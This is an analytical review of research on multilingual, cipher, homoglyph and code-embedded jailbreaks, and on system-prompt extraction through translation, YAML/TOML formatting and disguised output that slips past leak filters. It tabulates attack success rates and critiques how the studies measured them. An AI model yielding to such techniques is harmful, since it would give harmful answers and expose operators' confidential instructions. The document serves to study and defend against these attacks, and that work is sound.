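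Results in Javanese varied widely across three open models. Llama 2's chat version gave unsafe answers to only 1 per cent of plain Javanese prompts, but 20 per cent of its answers were invalid. Vicuna, which had no specific safety tuning, gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent and invalid answers to 57 per cent. SeaLLM-v2, whose developers had trained it on Southeast Asian languages including Javanese, gave unsafe answers to 6 per cent of prompts in Javanese, compared with 26 per cent in Bengali and 30 per cent in Swahili. A language can therefore be low-resource on the web without being a weak point in a particular model.

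### What changed in later models

Plain translation has become much less effective against the commercial models that researchers have retested. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested newer models with the same 520 AdvBench instructions in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers less than 1 per cent of the time in every language. Its rate in Bengali was 0.8 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent that Yong and colleagues had found for GPT-4 two years earlier. The two studies judged answers differently, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the difference in judging is unlikely to explain all of it.

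Atil and colleagues also used HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, and tried two jailbreaks on both sets. One rewrites the request in formal logic. The other adds rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals, along with text optimised to make the model begin its answer with agreement. Each cell below shows the unsafe rate on HarmBench as rounded percentages, with English on the left and the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu on the right.

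| Model | Plain request | Formal logic | Rules against refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 / 6 | 61 / 60 | 15 / 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 15 | 0 / 26 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 14 / 40 | 67 / 43 | 48 / 85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6 / 50 | 74 / 38 | 95 / 71 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2 / 30 | 60 / 39 | 100 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12 / 36 | 80 / 27 | 99 / 72 |

The study's main finding is that high-resource languages are safer under plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This describes the four open models fairly well. All four gave more unsafe answers to plain requests in the low-resource languages, and formal-logic jailbreaks worked better on all four in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting such odd requests in languages they handle well. In the formula, the jailbreak lowers refusal in every language, and how often the attack succeeds then depends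 on understanding.

The headline finding describes the two commercial models poorly. Language made almost no difference to how they handled plain requests. When a jailbreak added rules against refusing, however, both models and the larger Llama model were far more vulnerable in the low-resource languages than in English. Under this jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 declined in English to explain how to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter but gave numbered steps in Turkish.

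I would hesitate to call this a general property of low-resource languages, though.

Under the same jailbreak, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 82 per cent in Bengali, 38 in Swahili, 33 in Chinese, 31 in German and only 5 in Turkish.

The combination of language and jailbreak thus seems to matter more for strong models than the language alone, as it did for GPT-4 in Javanese. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) reached a similar conclusion about plain translation in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They sent 47 MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10 per cent of prompts in any language, with 17 per cent in Zulu and 13 per cent in Swahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages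 were not statistically significant. With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most of the models were also old by the time the study appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones.

Multi-turn conversations worked much better than single requests, and worked best in English. When the researchers replayed 55 jailbreak conversations by machine, the average success rate was 73 per cent in English, 69 in Afrikaans, 62 in Swahili, 49 in Zulu and 46 in Xhosa. Marx and Dunaiski cite earlier success rates of 67 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 40 per cent on GPT-4 for prompts that mix several languages.

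*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also reports that safeguards against jailbreaks are generally weaker outside English. The amount of text available for a language does not predict where they are weaker. Japanese, Korean and Swahili did particularly badly, with only about half of the answers acceptable for at least one of the two models tested, although Japanese and Korean have plenty of text. The Korean result differs from that of Lee and colleagues, who found closed commercial models slightly safer in Korean than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of request, which is another sign that the developer's choices matter as much as the language.

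### What distorts the figures

Most of these studies start from English prompts, so their results depend on the translation, though how much is unclear. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.2 to 11.2 per cent. Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, call translation quality the critical factor. They found that jailbreaks succeeded more often in languages with better machine translations, and that success rates rose when native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves.

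Their second finding is weaker than it looks. Human testers, unlike the automated replay, could adapt to the model's answers. They raised the success rate by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct, but by only 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. Better tactics could explain all of the gains in Xhosa and Zulu, and better translation may have added little.

Translation can still ruin individual prompts, as when the request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. This problem is probably worst in the languages discussed here. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project to build safety filters for Southeast Asia, reports that machine translation performs poorly for many of the region's languages.

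Judging only an English translation of the answer creates a different problem. Deng and colleagues ran every answer through Google Translate before a person or GPT-4 judged it. In an early trial with 15 prompts in 30 languages, the human and GPT-4 judgments agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both judged the same English text, so their agreement doesn't show that the translation was accurate. A fluent translation may make a garbled Javanese answer look like usable advice, and a clumsy one may do the reverse.

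Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers in the original language because their preliminary tests showed this was more accurate. Native speakers annotated samples of 100 answers in nine of the ten languages, with agreement scores of 0.70 to 0.86. The researchers had not yet found a Swahili speaker, so the Swahili figures have less support than the rest.

Incoherent answers also distort these results. Atil and colleagues reported only the share of unsafe answers, so nonsense can count as safe in their figures, a limitation they acknowledge. Under the formal-logic jailbreak, for instance, Qwen2.5 7B had an unsafe rate of only 12 per cent in Swahili, but the published rate doesn't show whether the model refused the other requests or failed to understand them. This doubt applies especially to the apparent safety of low-resource languages under jailbreaks.

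When Marx and Dunaiski tested single requests, language clearly affected how often models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages, has a separate category for "deflected" answers, so that a model isn't counted as safe when it has merely failed to understand.

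Even a coherent answer can be hard to classify. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes models that gave a warning in Malay, Telugu or Swahili and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automatic judge may classify such an answer as a refusal because of the warning. When human annotators disagreed with the model acting as judge, the study used the human label.

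Some later papers present these figures misleadingly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, still compares the 79 per cent for low-resource languages with a rate below 15 per cent for high-resource ones. The comparison does not show that the larger figure comes from four attempts. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates for plain Swahili requests with a rate of 83 per cent from MultiJail, and conclude that models have become much safer. But the 83 per cent comes from the intentional setting, which adds the English jailbreak. ChatGPT's rate for plain Swahili requests in 2023 was 8 per cent, so this comparison is not evidence that models have become much safer.

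### Javanese and Tagalog in regional benchmarks

Researchers in Southeast Asia have built tests that avoid some of these problems. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 prompts in Javanese, with matching versions in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The Javanese prompts began as machine translations, and native speakers reviewed and edited every prompt. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and SahabatAI, a model made for Indonesia. Their main finding was that models centred on Indonesian often gave unsafe answers, particularly in colloquial Indonesian and local languages.

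That agrees with the direction of the MultiJail result for Javanese, but "unsafe" has a broader meaning here. About a quarter of the prompts concern specifically Indonesian sensitivities, such as religion, separatism and the supernatural. A model can fail one of these by presenting a supernatural belief as scientific fact or by taking sides in a historical controversy. It may do so because it lacks the relevant knowledge, even if its refusals still work. Azmi and colleagues chose models known to handle Indonesian languages and left out local languages that a model did not support. This avoids testing a model in a language it can't read, but it does not measure how well the model understands Javanese.

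Filipino is a standardised form of Tagalog, and benchmarks may use either name. The evidence on Tagalog comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which tested safety filters in seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers checked the translations and also wrote prompts about local customs and taboos. The filters had to decide whether a prompt or an answer was harmful, so the results measure how well they recognised harm, not whether a chat model would refuse.

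The filters did worse in the regional languages than in English, usually by a modest amount. On translated prompts about general topics, the average score fell by 5.7 points on a scale of 100. GPT-4o, used as a filter, dropped only from 94.9 to 92.3, while OpenAI's moderation service dropped from 88.0 to 78.3. These scores average all seven languages, of which Tamil and Burmese were the hardest, so the scores for Tagalog alone were probably somewhat higher. Filters had much more trouble with requests for content that breaks local taboos, and they did badly on these in English too, so the difficulty was evidently not just one of language.

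*SEALGuard* (2025) also tests filters, in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-HELM* (2025), a broader evaluation of models for the region, has a Filipino safety task, but it only tests whether models can detect toxic text. A model could do that well and still answer a harmful request in Filipino. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that models can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

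*FilBench* (2025) addresses the other half of the claim by testing how well models understand and generate Filipino. Using it here would also require the same model's refusal rate on harmful requests in Tagalog, and both scores in English. The headline results of the regional safety benchmarks do not pair ability scores with refusal rates. For Javanese, there is at least a jailbreak rate for two named models, but both are old and neither has a matching ability score. For Tagalog, the scores for filters and toxicity detection can't replace a refusal rate.

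## How COBOL, Base64 and ciphers differ from natural languages

Javanese and Tagalog are spoken languages, each with its own words for almost anything a user might ask about. COBOL has only a few hundred fixed words for instructing a computer, and programmers supply the rest from their own language. Base64 is a rule for rewriting existing text and has no words of its own. The table shows what happens to the sentence "The lamp is blue." in each case.

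| Kind | Example | Result | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Tagalog | Asul ang lampara. | Know the Tagalog words and their order |
| Programming language | COBOL | MOVE "BLUE" TO LAMP-COLOR. | Know what MOVE does and read the English |
| Encoding | Caesar cipher, three places | Wkh odps lv eoxh. | Move each letter back three places |
| Encoding | Base64 | VGhlIGxhbXAgaXMgYmx1ZS4= | Turn groups of characters back into letters |

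The COBOL line keeps the important English words, all of which the Tagalog version replaces. MOVE copies a value, and the rest of the meaning is in the string "BLUE" and the programmer's chosen name, LAMP-COLOR. The programmer could also put the whole English sentence in a comment, which the computer ignores. IBM (2024) describes COBOL's syntax as English-like and nearly self-explanatory. A harmful request inside a COBOL program would therefore normally contain the same English words that safety tuning covers.

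Base64 and cipher text can be decoded exactly into the original English, so a model that has seen enough Base64 to learn the rule can apply everything it knows about English to the decoded text. By contrast, a model that has seen little Tagalog will misunderstand some Tagalog requests, however well it knows English.

### Why some encodings are hard to read

Computers store an English letter as a byte, a group of eight binary digits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 digits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. *MetaCipher* (2025) gives the example of "Man", which becomes "TWFu". The groups don't follow word boundaries, so a word's encoding depends on where it starts. On its own, "lamp" becomes bGFtcA==, but in the sentence above, it and the spaces on either side become IGxhbXAg.

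A model also reads text in tokens, which can be several characters long. The program that splits the text, the tokeniser, usually gives a common word such as "lamp" its own token. It cuts Base64 into fragments that may not line up with Base64's four-character groups, so the model has to work out which letters each fragment contains before it can recognise a word. The Caesar cipher keeps spaces and word lengths, but it turns "lamp" into "odps", which isn't a word, and the model has to shift individual letters even though one token may contain several.

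Familiarity can make up for this. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, held conversations with GPT-4 in several ciphers. GPT-4 gave natural, relevant answers 94 per cent of the time in the Caesar cipher but only 24 per cent in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet and is no harder for a person to decode. Ciphers the researchers made up, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, did not work.

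Newer models lose less accuracy when they have to decode a question. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the input reduced accuracy more, even among the ciphers alone (a rank correlation of 0.59). This fits the tokenisation explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the token count includes the attack's instructions as well as the encoded question. The study measured the accuracy of models' answers, not how often they refused.

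### Exposure that grows with ability

An encoded request can only succeed on a model that can decode it, so a model may become more vulnerable to such requests as it improves. Two studies from 2023 found this when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. In the Base64 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 harmful requests when both request and answer were encoded, three when only the request was, and one in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 29 of the 32 when both were encoded. GPT-4 also gave mostly unclear answers in ROT13, a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, with 20 unclear answers, seven refusals and five requests answered.

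Yuan and colleagues used more requests and recorded how often the models understood them. These are their English results for requests about crime, in per cent. "Valid" means natural and relevant, and ASCII here means writing each character as its code number.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5, valid | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
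| Morse code | 0 | – | 86 | 55 |
| Caesar cipher | 0 | – | 94 | 73 |
| ASCII | 48 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
| Cipher role-play in plain English | 100 | 38 | 96 | 71 |

In ASCII, GPT-4's unsafe rate was nearly twice GPT-3.5's. The ratio of unsafe to valid answers was about 78 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 68 per cent for GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have refused slightly more of what it understood. In the formula u(1 − r), u doubled while 1 − r fell only a little. These estimates are rough because the valid rates come from samples of 50 answers and some invalid answers may have been counted as unsafe.

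The last row gives reason to doubt that the ciphers themselves contributed much. In every cipher test, Yuan and colleagues also told the model to act as a cipher expert and showed it examples of unsafe answers. When they kept the role and the examples but used plain English, GPT-4's answers were unsafe 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the Caesar cipher. With the examples but no role, the rate was 1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models have a "secret cipher". A simpler explanation is that the role-play made following instructions conflict with refusing, which is the other failure that Wei and colleagues described.

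Later work still found that more capable models can be more vulnerable. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports that larger models were better at decoding complex layered ciphers and more vulnerable to jailbreaks that used them. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, stacking one to six ciphers on each request. Reasoning seemed to make the model safer when there was one cipher, but with two or more, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning than without it. The success rate with reasoning peaked above 65 per cent at three ciphers, while the rate without reasoning had a lower peak at two. The model also recovered less of the request as ciphers were added, which would explain why success eventually fell.

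### When a refusal is not a sign of safety

Small current models show a different pattern. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with homoglyphs, which are almost identical characters from other alphabets. They tested 100 harmful requests and, unlike most studies of encodings, 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The figures are refusal rates in per cent.

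| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, plain | Harmless, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92 | 99 | 10 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92 | 91 | 11 | 30 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 95 | 93 | 16 | 48 |
| Mistral, 7B | 38 | 91 | 1 | 63 |

Under this encoding, Llama refused harmless and harmful requests equally often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A test with only harmful requests would miss this and make all four models look safe. Mistral refused harmful requests more than twice as often in homoglyphs as in plain text, the opposite of what mismatched generalisation predicts.

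None of these models could read Base64, which means that the GPT-4 result from 2023 does not carry over to every model released since.

The researchers put each encoded request in a template that identified the encoding and included an instruction to work with it. To separate the effect of the template from that of the characters, they also put ordinary text in the same template. The template accounted for most of the lost ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in two of the models, and the characters accounted for most of it in a third. The wording around an encoded request can therefore make a model either more or less likely to refuse. It made GPT-4 comply in 2023 and helped make some of these models refuse nearly everything.

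The difference between plain and encoded text persisted through further training. Over the stages of Tülu's published training recipe, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 under encoding. The training evidently affected responses to encoded text too, but the encoded gap remained about 35 points smaller. These results concern small open models and may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

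### Filters trained against encodings

A filter must also be able to read an encoded request to catch it, unless it blocks the format itself. Wei and colleagues warned that a filter weaker than the model it protects would miss requests that the model can decode. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, blocked no more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts in any true cipher. The filters' base models could not decode 12 and 14 of the study's 19 encodings, respectively. The filters therefore probably missed the prompts because they could not read them, although the researchers could not establish what the filters had recovered from the ciphers.

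A filter can read an encoded prompt and still fail to block it. The filters blocked many more prompts when the encoding only inserted invisible characters between the visible ones. Even so, for about 8 in 100 prompts in Llama Guard and 7 in 100 in WildGuard, the researchers detected the harmful content in the filter's activations although the filter had labeled the prompt safe.

Anthropic trained filters for this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It generated examples of permitted and forbidden content, then made more by translating and paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. It also trained the input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, so the filter can stop some requests without decoding them. With filters on both input and output, the system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training,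 compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. Adding the filters increased computing by 23.7 per cent and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 95 per cent figure covers many kinds of jailbreak, not just encodings.

Zhu and colleagues tested the deployed successor on 25 harmful biology prompts. For most of the jailbreaks, it caught nearly all attempts. Some complex ciphers got past it 52 to 92 per cent of the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy when using them. An attacker therefore needs a cipher that the model can decode better than the filter can, and even then the cipher may make the answer worse.

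*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. Human testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be chance. All of Anthropic's filters screen for dangerous knowledge, so a system prompt containing shop policies would not trigger them.

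### Requests inside program code

Code changes a request less than a cipher does, because the words usually stay readable. Ren, Gao and colleagues' *CodeAttack* (2024) placed the words of a harmful English request inside an unfinished program that the model had to complete. With the most effective version for each model, the attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on all eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

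On average, the attack worked better the less the stored request looked like a sentence. The success rate rose from 51 per cent when the program stored the request as one piece of text to 78 per cent in the version least like ordinary English. For the smaller Llama 2 model, however, the rate fell from 88 to 54 per cent between the last two versions, because the model often misread the program and took a single word for the whole task.

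For the claim about COBOL, the most relevant test changed the programming language and kept the request as one piece of text. Ren and colleagues used 50 requests and got these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Program in Python | Program in C++ | Program in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude 1 | 92 | 92 | 96 |

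Ren and colleagues conclude that safety tuning works less well in less popular programming languages. GPT-4's results fit that explanation, since its attack success rate rose mainly in Go, which makes up a much smaller share of public code than Python or C++. Claude 2's results don't, because its rate tripled in C++, which Ren and colleagues count as popular, and Go added only one more success in 50. The two weaker models complied so often in Python that switching languages could hardly raise their rates. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2024) also reports a significant difference between Go and Python, so the choice of language can matter, but popularity may not be the reason.

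Ren and colleagues suspect that training on code teaches models to finish a program even when its content is unsafe. Adding a harmless sorting routine to the attack raised its success rate from 32 to 42 per cent on GPT-4 and from 36 to 54 per cent on Claude 2, but adding it to a plain harmful request had no effect. The attack also succeeded more often on CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, than on the original (93 per cent compared with 40). The extra training may have made CodeLlama better at following the program or weakened its refusals in general.

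### How well models know COBOL

Models read COBOL much better than they write it. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured both by checking whether the models' programs passed a set of tests. For writing from a description, they used zorse-project's *COBOLEval*, a COBOL version of the Python exercises in HumanEval. For translation, they built a set of 143 matching COBOL and Java programs. COBOL-Coder is also the name of the model they trained for COBOL. The figures are percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt.

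| Model | Writing COBOL from a description | COBOL to Java | Java to COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.8 | 72.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.4 | 85.3 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 4.1 | 89.5 | 3.9 |
| COBOL-Coder, 14B | 49.3 | 83.9 | 34.9 |

A model has to understand most of a COBOL program to translate it into working Java, so the middle column is the best available measure of how well models read COBOL. It probably overstates the models' ability, because the programs solve short, familiar exercises and language models wrote the first drafts of the COBOL versions. Scores for writing COBOL also depend on how the test is set up. *COBOLAssist* (2026) cites a result on the same benchmark in which GPT-4 scored below 10.3.

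More recent models still do poorly on realistic COBOL work. In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) gave models tools to compile and run programs and set them tasks such as payroll processing and insurance claims. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 34.8 per cent of the COBOL tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 18.1 per cent, although the same models scored above 70 per cent on tests of modern programming. Many COBOL errors are silent, so a program can run and produce a plausible but wrong payroll. The benchmark comes from Factory, which sells a coding agent. *Legacy-Bench* describes COBOL ability as "near zero" for both fixing and writing programs, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures.

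Models are weak at COBOL mainly because they have little of it to learn from, which makes it a low-resource language like Javanese. *Evaluating Perturbation Robustness of Generative Systems That Use COBOL Code Inputs* (2026) notes that most business COBOL is proprietary, so it is unavailable for training. Dau and colleagues found 40,829 distinct COBOL files on GitHub and got 31,492 of them to compile, for a total of 38.4 million tokens. By comparison, StarCoder2, a general programming model, learned from more than 3 trillion tokens of code.

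None of these benchmarks measures refusal, and *CodeAttack* did not include COBOL, so the COBOL part of the claim is an inference from other programming languages. The inference has some support because models read short COBOL programs well, developers probably include little COBOL in safety tuning, and GPT-4 was more vulnerable when the program around a request was in Go rather than Python.

But that result comes from one 2023 model on 50 requests, and Claude 2's jump in C++ suggests that something other than rarity was involved. Changing Python to COBOL also leaves an English request in English, so both the model and a filter can still recognise it. Putting a request inside a program did get past the refusals of older models, but there is little reason to expect COBOL to do this better than Python.

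## Whether a change of language or format releases a hidden prompt

The studies of languages and encodings so far measured whether models answer harmful requests. The lamp shop's system prompt, which caps discounts and forbids talk of suppliers, is harmless, so training a model to refuse questions about weapons does not teach it to withhold that prompt. The model will withhold the prompt only if it has also learned to put the operator's instructions ahead of the user's. Developers teach models this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, with examples in which the two conflict. Evidence that a change of language or encoding weakens refusals of harmful requests therefore does not prove that it also exposes the prompt. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) found that even safety-tuned models were highly vulnerable to prompt extraction.

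The formula for jailbreaks needs some changes before it fits hidden prompts. Let u be the chance that a model understands the request and can write the answer in the form requested. Let c be the chance that it then keeps the prompt confidential, and f the chance that a filter stops a leak the model would otherwise make. Then:

chance of a leak = u(1 − c)(1 − f)

The claim about Javanese and Tagalog is about c, but a change of language can affect all three terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model keeps its prompt confidential half the time in every language, that u is 1 in English and 0.95 in Japanese, and that a filter catches 98 per cent of leaks in English but only 10 per cent in Japanese. Switching from English to Japanese then raises the chance of a leak from 1 per cent to about 43 per cent, although the model itself is no more likely to reveal its prompt.

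### How much plain English recovers

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, gave known prompts to 11 models and tried to extract them. The prompts were instructions written by a language model, opening messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and entries from a public list of chatbot roles, such as food critic. They wrote five requests in plain English and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. To save money, they tried only the 15 most effective requests on GPT-4, where recovering a prompt cost less than a dollar. A separate model then chose the most credible reply as the guess at the prompt.

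They scored each guess in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the guess, character for character, so a changed capital letter is enough to fail. An approximate match uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

share recovered = tokens in the LCS / tokens in the prompt

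A guess passes if it recovers at least 90 per cent of the prompt's tokens in order. For a 200-token prompt the threshold is 180 tokens, so a guess that recovers 184 passes and one that recovers 170 fails.

A guess can pass even if it gets an important instruction wrong. If "offer no discount above 10 per cent" were recovered as "offer a discount above 10 per cent", the guess would miss about one token in 200. One guess in the study dropped the words "or equal to" from a rule about numbers and still passed, with a score of 90.9 per cent. Invented sentences do not lower the score, because it measures only how much of the true prompt the guess contains.

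These are the results for five of the models, as percentages averaged over the three sources:

| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

Requests in plain English therefore recovered most prompts from every model, and on GPT-4 a change of language could have added at most 14 points. But nobody had told these models to keep the prompts secret. In the formula, c was probably low and there was no filter, so the rates mostly measure how well the models could repeat a text on request. That would also explain why Alpaca, the least capable of the five, leaked least, although the correlation between ability and leakage across all 11 models was weak (0.28).

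Telling a model to keep its prompt secret can make extraction much less likely to succeed. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), adding a defensive instruction cut one success rate from 93 to 16.5 per cent and another from 87 per cent to zero. A more useful test of whether changing the language releases a hidden prompt would therefore use a model that has such an instruction and follows it in English.

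### Bing Chat in Japanese

Bing Chat's hidden prompt told it to refuse to discuss its instructions. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the prompt in English, they failed, but when they asked for it in Japanese, they got a long text that read like a full set of instructions once translated back. They think the English request probably failed because Microsoft ran a filter that blocked any reply repeating the prompt word for word. If so, Bing Chat generated its prompt in both languages, and the filter missed the Japanese version because it looked for the English text.

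The researchers had planned for such a filter by choosing languages that share little vocabulary with English, including Finnish and Japanese, to make a match less likely. Neither is one of the low-resource languages the claim is about, so weak safety tuning isn't needed to explain the result.

Weak safety tuning could also explain the result. The requests to Bing Chat were written in the target language, so the request and the reply changed language together. An English request for Japanese output and a Japanese request for English output would have separated the two effects. If a filter was responsible, the first request should succeed and the second fail. If there was no filter and Japanese requests weakened the model's confidentiality, the opposite should happen.

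The researchers wrote their requests to Google's Bard in English and asked only for the output in German, Spanish, French or Dutch. They considered the resulting texts consistent with one another. This suggests that a model will translate its prompt for someone who asks in English, but it doesn't establish what happened in Bing Chat, a different product with different safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues then tested their own filter, which returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared any run of five words with the prompt. It cut the success rate of the ordinary English requests to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5.

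Next, they asked three other models to disguise their output, either by adding symbols between the words or by using a Caesar cipher, and then reversed the disguise. Each cell gives the rate of approximate matches for ordinary requests without the filter, then for disguised output with the filter on.

| Model | Generated instructions | Shared conversations | Chatbot roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7B | 53.6 → 0.0 | 72.4 → 0.2 | 77.8 → 0.0 |
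| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 97.8 → 34.8 | 85.4 → 24.4 | 97.4 → 46.4 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 99.8 → 79.8 | 91.8 → 69.2 | 94.1 → 68.0 |

The filter could not detect disguised text from any of the three models. The models differed in u, the ability to produce the disguise. Alpaca mostly couldn't produce it, so its prompts stayed hidden, while Llama 2 followed the instructions well enough to leak most of its prompts. None of the three could use the Caesar cipher effectively, and nearly all the successes came from the added symbols. A model that handles ciphers better would give an attacker more ways around the same filter.

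This is the clearest demonstration that a change of form alone can release a hidden prompt. The models had not been told to keep their prompts secret, so the change of form only had to get past a filter, not a refusal. Translation should also get past such a filter.

### YAML, TOML and Base64

Asking for another output format can also reveal a hidden prompt when there is no filter to evade. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this on seven models in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, with formats that included YAML and TOML. Programmers use both for settings files, and ordinary words stay readable in them. In YAML, the lamp shop's discount rule might become "max_discount: 10".

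The researchers wrote 80 system prompts, each with something sensitive in it, such as an access key or a confidential policy. They kept the 46 for which every model had withheld the protected information when asked for it directly. Then they asked each model for its instructions in a series of formats, always with the same wording apart from the format's name. These are the success rates for four of the models, in per cent:

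| Model | YAML | TOML | JSON | ROT13 | Base64 | Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 91 | 24 | 30 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 87 | 59 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 63 | 37 | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 89 | 87 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 15 |

The other three models leaked in 50 to 77 per cent of cases in YAML and 17 to 26 per cent in Base64. However, their published rates are consistent with totals of 29 to 34 prompts per model, not 46.

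Disguise does not explain why YAML worked better than Base64 and Morse code, since YAML hides almost nothing. Rarity does not explain it either, since YAML is common in training data. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the request as a formatting job, and so did not recognise it as a request for something confidential. This explanation places the failure in c. It resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, because the model's training to carry out a routine task works against its training to keep a secret.

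Base64 may have done poorly because the models write it badly, or because the judge missed some leaks. The judge, a language model called gpt-oss-120B, had to recognise the prompt inside Base64 or Morse code. Sahu and colleagues checked a random sample of its verdicts by hand.

The comparison between formats is more reliable than the comparison with direct requests. Direct requests have a success rate of zero because the researchers discarded every system prompt for which a direct request worked. The direct requests also asked for the protected fact, such as the key, while the others asked for the whole system prompt. The study did not test a request for the whole prompt in ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues found that such requests often succeed, at least on models without orders to refuse, so some of the 96 per cent success rate for GPT-4.1 mini may not be due to YAML.

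Sahu and colleagues also used a looser definition of success than the earlier study. They counted any fragment or paraphrase of the prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues required 90 per cent of it. A reply that described the lamp shop's discount policy without giving the number would have counted as a leak. Adding a single word to the request for TOML consistently raised the success rate, so the difference between YAML and JSON could partly be due to how the requests were worded.

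The published results do not include COBOL. Given the high extraction rates for YAML and TOML, a model would plausibly also write its prompt into a COBOL program. But this would probably work because the request looks like a routine programming task, so Python might work just as well.

### French and the 363 models

The largest study so far, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini's *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), seems at first to support the claim about languages. It covered a catalog of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, including through translation. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

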